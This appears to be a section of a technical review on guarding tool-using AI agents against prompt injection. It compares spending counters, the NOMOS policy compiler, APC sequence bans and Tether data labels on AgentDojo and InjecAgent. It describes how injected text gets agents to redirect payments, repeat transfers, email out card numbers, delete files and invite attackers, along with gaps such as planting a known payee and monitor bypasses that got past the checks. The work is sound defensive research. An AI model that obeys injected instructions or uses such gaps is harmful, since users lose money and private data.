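An attacker can do harm with permitted calls even if every limit is correct, the tool reads each value exactly as the check did, and the agent has no other route to its tools. Checking each call separately allows any calls in the permitted set A, in any order and number, whether or not the user wanted them.

Four kinds of harm can get past such a check. In the table's examples, a company lets an agent pay its saved payees up to 500 dollars per transfer, read its files and send email.

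| Kind of harm | Example | Why the check allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice | A line in an invoice leads the agent to pay the landlord instead of the supplier | Both are saved payees |
| Too many calls | The agent pays the supplier 40 times | Each payment is within the limit |
| Harmful sequence | The agent reads the customer list, then emails it to an outsider | The company permits both actions |
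| Text alone | The agent tells the user that the supplier has changed banks | The answer is not a tool call |

Some of the attacks that got past AgentCap only changed what the agent wrote. All three attacks that got past CapScope used permissions that an agent legitimately held.

### A limit on each transfer and a limit on the total

A limit of 500 dollars per transfer does not limit the total:

40 × 500 = 20,000.

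To limit the total, the enforcement point needs a counter. Let B be the most that the agent may spend and S the amount it has already committed. The enforcement point allows a transfer of a dollars only if

S + a ≤ B,

and it then adds a to S before the transfer starts. If B is 2,000, the first four transfers of 500 pass and the fifth fails. The comparison and the addition must happen as a single step, so that simultaneous transfers can't slip past the limit. If a payment's outcome is unknown, its amount has to stay in S until someone finds out whether the money moved.

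This counter conflicts with offline checking. S changes with every payment, so a signed warrant can't contain its current value. If four gateways accept the same warrant and each keeps its own count up to 2,000, the agent can spend 8,000. The gateways could share one counter, but each payment would need a network connection. Giving each gateway a fixed share of 500 would keep the total at 2,000 without a connection, but a gateway that had used up its share would refuse a legitimate payment even if the others had some of theirs left.

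Delegation also makes total spending harder to limit. Niyikiza's central rule compares the individual calls that two warrants permit and does not account for how often an agent makes them. If warrants carried limits on total spending, an orchestrator with a limit of 2,000 could derive ten child warrants with limits of 2,000 each. No child's limit would exceed its parent's, but together the children would permit spending of 20,000. The counter therefore has to belong to the root warrant and include every payment made under its descendants.

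Losing offline checking may matter little for payments, because Niyikiza's draft already requires enforcement points to share a record of used proofs for such actions. The same database could hold the running total.

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, AgentCore's rules about earlier calls can keep a running total like this. The rules cover only one session, so a company that wants a daily limit has to store the count with the bank account.

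### NOMOS: from a written policy to a gate

Many companies already have written policies that limit what staff may do, but someone has to turn the sentences into rules that code can enforce. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that does most of this work:

1. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules, using conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times.
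3. Code checks whether each candidate could work, repairs or rejects the defective ones, and keeps those that most of the five attempts produced.
4. Code writes the remaining rules to a file, and a gate applies them to every call without using a model.

The gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If an agent repeats an injected claim that the user has approved a payment, the repetition has no effect on the gate's decision.

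The checks in step 3 catch rules that would make an agent useless. One shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer first. The model turned this clause into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that authenticate customers. The compiler removed those two tools from the rule. When Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks, 8 of 14 rules for an airline and 3 of 5 for the shop could not function.

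This verification shows that a rule can work, but not that it matches the policy clause it came from. For example, the policy for AgentDojo's travel tasks permits a calendar event only if the user requested its title and participants, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change. One user had asked the agent to send an email, so the gate let the agent create a calendar event that an attacker wanted.

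In customer-service tests on another benchmark, the rules still cut the share of the agent's changes that broke the tested policy clauses from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop.

### Attacks that AgentDojo counted and calls that ran

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each setting. Outside banking, several clauses name the targets of the benchmark's attacks, so the results there are weaker evidence about new attacks. The main banking rule permits payments only to someone the user named or who appears in the account's transaction history. The agent attempted a call to the attacker's account, or with the attacker's password, in 183 of 432 attacked banking cases, and the gate blocked every such call.

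The researchers also checked whether a malicious call ran in each case that AgentDojo counted as a successful attack. All figures in the table are percentages of attacked cases. The undefended Llama run for the workspace covered only 420 of 560 cases.

| Setting | Gemma-4-26B: counted as successful, without → with the gate | Gemma-4-26B: counted, and a malicious call ran with the gate | Llama-3.3-70B: counted as successful, without → with the gate | Llama-3.3-70B: counted, and a malicious call ran with the gate |
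|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5 → 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.1 → 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Slack | 70.5 → 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.0 → 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Travel | 10.0 → 3.6 | 0.7 | 60.7 → 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Workspace | 7.3 → 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.6 → 0.4 | 0.0 |

With Llama and the gate, AgentDojo counted 21 successful attacks, but a malicious call ran in only two of them. Eleven of the others were in Slack, where the attacker wanted the agent to invite a stranger, add them to a channel and then remove them. The gate blocked all three calls each time, but AgentDojo still counted a success because its test for this goal checks which calls the agent attempted, whether or not they ran. In two workspace cases, the conversation grew too long for the model, which the benchmark's software also recorded as a successful attack.

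In the other six cases, the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a hotel. These attacks succeeded through text alone, without any malicious call running.

AgentDojo also missed harm that did occur. In eight of 288 banking cases, Gemma followed an injection and made a payment, but sent it to a payee already in the user's history, so the attacker's goal failed. The gate allowed this because it treats any payment to a known payee as requested. Llama did the same in 11 of 140 cases and sent $41,250 in total, including four transfers of $10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question. A limit on the total could have stopped most of these transfers.

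The money at least went to people the user had paid before, but the rule may be easier to exploit outside the benchmark. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could send the user a small payment to appear in the transaction history as a known payee. AgentDojo's attackers can't do this, so the tests don't cover this attack.

The benchmark also missed deletions in nine of Llama's 560 workspace cases. The attacker had told the agent to email the user's data to an outside address and then delete files or messages. The gate refused the email, so AgentDojo recorded a failed attack. But the agent still deleted 37 of the user's emails across eight cases, because the rule for deleting email checked only that the user had asked for some change. In two cases it deleted files 1 and 2, because the user's request contained those numbers as list numbers and the gate treated them as file names.

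### Card details sent to an address the user had named

One of the two malicious calls that ran with Llama was an email containing the user's passport and credit-card numbers. The user had asked the agent to email a certain address, and the injection made the agent send the numbers there. The policy forbids sending such details to an address the user did not name. The user had named this one, so neither the written clause nor the compiled rule prohibited the email.

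The rule did what the policy required, so a better compiler would not have helped. The user had approved a recipient for one message, but under the policy that approval covered anything sent to that person. A label on the card number listing who may read it, as in CaMeL, could have blocked the email.

Stricter rules about recipients can also make an agent much less useful. With no attack present, the gate reduced the share of ordinary Slack tasks that Gemma completed from 90.5 to 14.3 percent. Many of those tasks require the agent to use a channel or link that it finds by reading messages, and the rule can't distinguish such a link from one that an attacker planted. In banking, where users more often name the payee or have paid them before, the share fell only from 79.2 to 70.8 percent.

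### Grading the action instead of the goal

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, found another attack that AgentDojo had missed, because it checked only for an email. With GPT-4o mini, Debenedetti and colleagues' limit on tools reduced the attack success rate in the workspace setting from 40 percent to zero. But in one run without the email tool, the agent put the attacker's message in a calendar event and invited the attacker.

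Owiredu-Ashley instead grades each run by its worst action, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 6 (a series of increasingly harmful actions). An action scores higher if it can't be undone, reaches another person or gives someone new access. With a defense that marks untrusted text with delimiters, the attack success rate fell from 48 to 40 percent, but the number of runs at the two worst levels rose from one to three. That rise could easily be chance, but the missed invitation alone shows that a zero from AgentDojo doesn't rule out harmful calls.

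### A simulated compromise in *Bounded Agents*

A check on sequences needs a record of what the agent has already done. In *Bounded Agents*, Xabier Muruaga describes the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), in which a gateway keeps this record for each session. It sorts calls into types, such as reading a document or sending something outside the company, and the operator lists pairs of types that must not occur in the same session. Let E be the set of types the agent has already used and X the set of forbidden pairs. The gateway refuses a new call of type t if

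{s, t} ∈ X for any s in E.

If X contains the pair "read" and "send outside", the agent can't email anything to an outsider after reading a document. Unlike AgentCap's ban on certain pairs of tokens, this ban can't lapse when a token expires. APC can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a document, copying it into another file and sending that file to a colleague. It also keeps budgets, and when an agent passes on a budget, it also passes on the amount already used.

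Muruaga proved that no sequence of allowed calls can produce a prohibited outcome if the gateway handles calls one at a time and X, the list of banned pairs of actions, includes at least one pair that each such outcome requires. On InjecAgent, APC blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9 percent of them succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair from the list. APC can also lift the ban on a pair if the user's task needs both actions, such as reading a report and emailing it to a client. An attacker may then be able to use the same pair.

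Muruaga inserted the attacker's call into the run after the agent's first legitimate tool call, as if the attacker had full control of the model. This kept the model's resistance to attack from affecting the results. The test covered 609 AgentDojo cases, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent.

| Type of attack | Success without APC | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
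| Deleting or removing something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing or creating a record | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some attacks failed even without APC because the inserted call needed information that the agent had not yet read. The test also inserts the attack at one fixed point, so it doesn't represent an attacker who spreads malicious calls over a long session or learns from refusals.

Eighteen attacks succeeded despite APC. In 14 of them, the attacker's call was of the same type as one the user's task needed. Twelve of these created a calendar event and two changed a scheduled payment. In the other four, the agent deleted a file after reading something, a pair of actions missing from the list. Adding that pair would stop those four attacks, but a longer list wouldn't help when a single permitted call does the damage. In InjecAgent's 510 cases of that kind, 60.4 percent of attacks succeeded with APC.

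In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6, APC reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person approving high-impact calls.

Muruaga also compared APC with Progent. APC and Progent with hand-written policies both had an attack success rate of zero. Progent completed 59.7 percent of banking tasks and 88.5 percent of workspace tasks, and APC completed 58.8 and 86.7 percent. The zeros are little help in judging which system is safer. The comparison evidently used ordinary injections rather than inserted calls, since 18 inserted calls had got past APC. Owiredu-Ashley found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took no harmful action in the workspace setting even without a defense. A fairer comparison would insert the attacker's calls into Progent's runs too.

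### Tether: labels that follow the data

APC remembers that an agent has read something but not where the contents went. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a system for coding agents that remembers this by putting labels on files. Suppose `servers.csv` is sensitive and `report.txt` is public, and the policy permits uploads of public files only. The agent proposes three commands:

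1. Upload `report.txt` to GitHub. The file is public, so Tether allows the upload.
2. Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt`. Tether allows the copy and changes the label of `report.txt` to "sensitive".
3. Upload `report.txt` to GitHub again. Tether refuses.

The first and third commands are identical, so a check based only on the command can't distinguish them. The label also stays with the data through any number of intermediate copies. A different public file stays public, so the agent can still upload it, which a ban on all uploads after reading would prevent.

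Tether runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system instead of predicting its effects from its text. It records the program's requests to the operating system and holds any network request at a proxy. It then translates this record into 11 kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. The changes become permanent only if the policy allows them. This also covers scripts, which CapScope can't inspect. If a test file tried to replace a signing key during `pytest`, Tether would detect the write before it reached the real file.

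Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean and proved seven properties of the policy they tested. Two of these are that secret data never leaves the local machine and that an agent can't gain administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data. The proofs cover every sequence of the 11 actions, however long.

The proofs assume but do not show that Tether correctly translates real programs into these actions. The researchers tested this translation with randomly generated file operations and by having Gemini 3.8 Flash try to bypass the monitor. The attacks exposed several gaps, including hard links that Tether did not track. Over three versions, the attack success rate fell from 40 percent to zero.

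The main test replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of system administration and software work. In some runs the agent also carried out a harmful side task. The table compares Tether with the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
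| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could follow every action. The researchers left out runs that used background processes or databases, which Tether can block but not follow in detail. They also left out attacks that depend on the meaning of what the agent writes, such as harmful code in a file it is allowed to edit. By their count, a model had to read the content to judge the agent's behavior in 28.2 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1 percent in the other. They refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so a policy for unfamiliar work would probably make more mistakes.

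Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files, and a user might have welcomed some of those refusals. Another 17 involved reading secret or sensitive files, often through a search of the whole disk. Tether detects that the search opened a secret file but not whether any of its contents reached the agent, so it treats them as if they did.

### How far memory closes each gap

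Memory of earlier calls helps most when an agent makes too many calls, because a shared counter enforces the limit exactly. But the counter has to count the right thing over the right period. APC's budgets and AgentCore's totals both reset each session. Tether can't yet count actions, which Sistla and colleagues leave to later work.

APC stops harmful sequences that contain combinations someone has listed, and Tether stops flows of data that someone has labeled. Rules of this kind can easily leave gaps. In an example from AWS, a rule stops the agent from inventing an account number by permitting transfers only to accounts whose balance the agent looked up earlier in the session. If the lookup tool accepted any account, injected text could have the agent look up the attacker's account first, and the rule would then permit the transfer.

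A history of earlier calls does little to stop an agent from choosing the wrong one of two permitted payees, because it doesn't show which one the user meant. A record of what the user confirmed, as in the design by Xu, Fan and colleagues, can do more. If the record contains only a payment of 98 dollars to the supplier, a payment to the landlord doesn't match it. This works only if the user named the supplier and the amount or confirmed them later. Yu and colleagues say their gate needs a rule linking each payment to a request for that payment, but they have not tested one.

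None of this state controls what the agent tells the user. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a trusted model to judge content, but the guarantee would then depend on that model being right. Harmful text can also undermine the checks on later calls. Suppose the agent reports that the supplier has changed banks and gives the attacker's account number. If the user believes this and types the number into the next request, a provenance check will treat the number as trusted.
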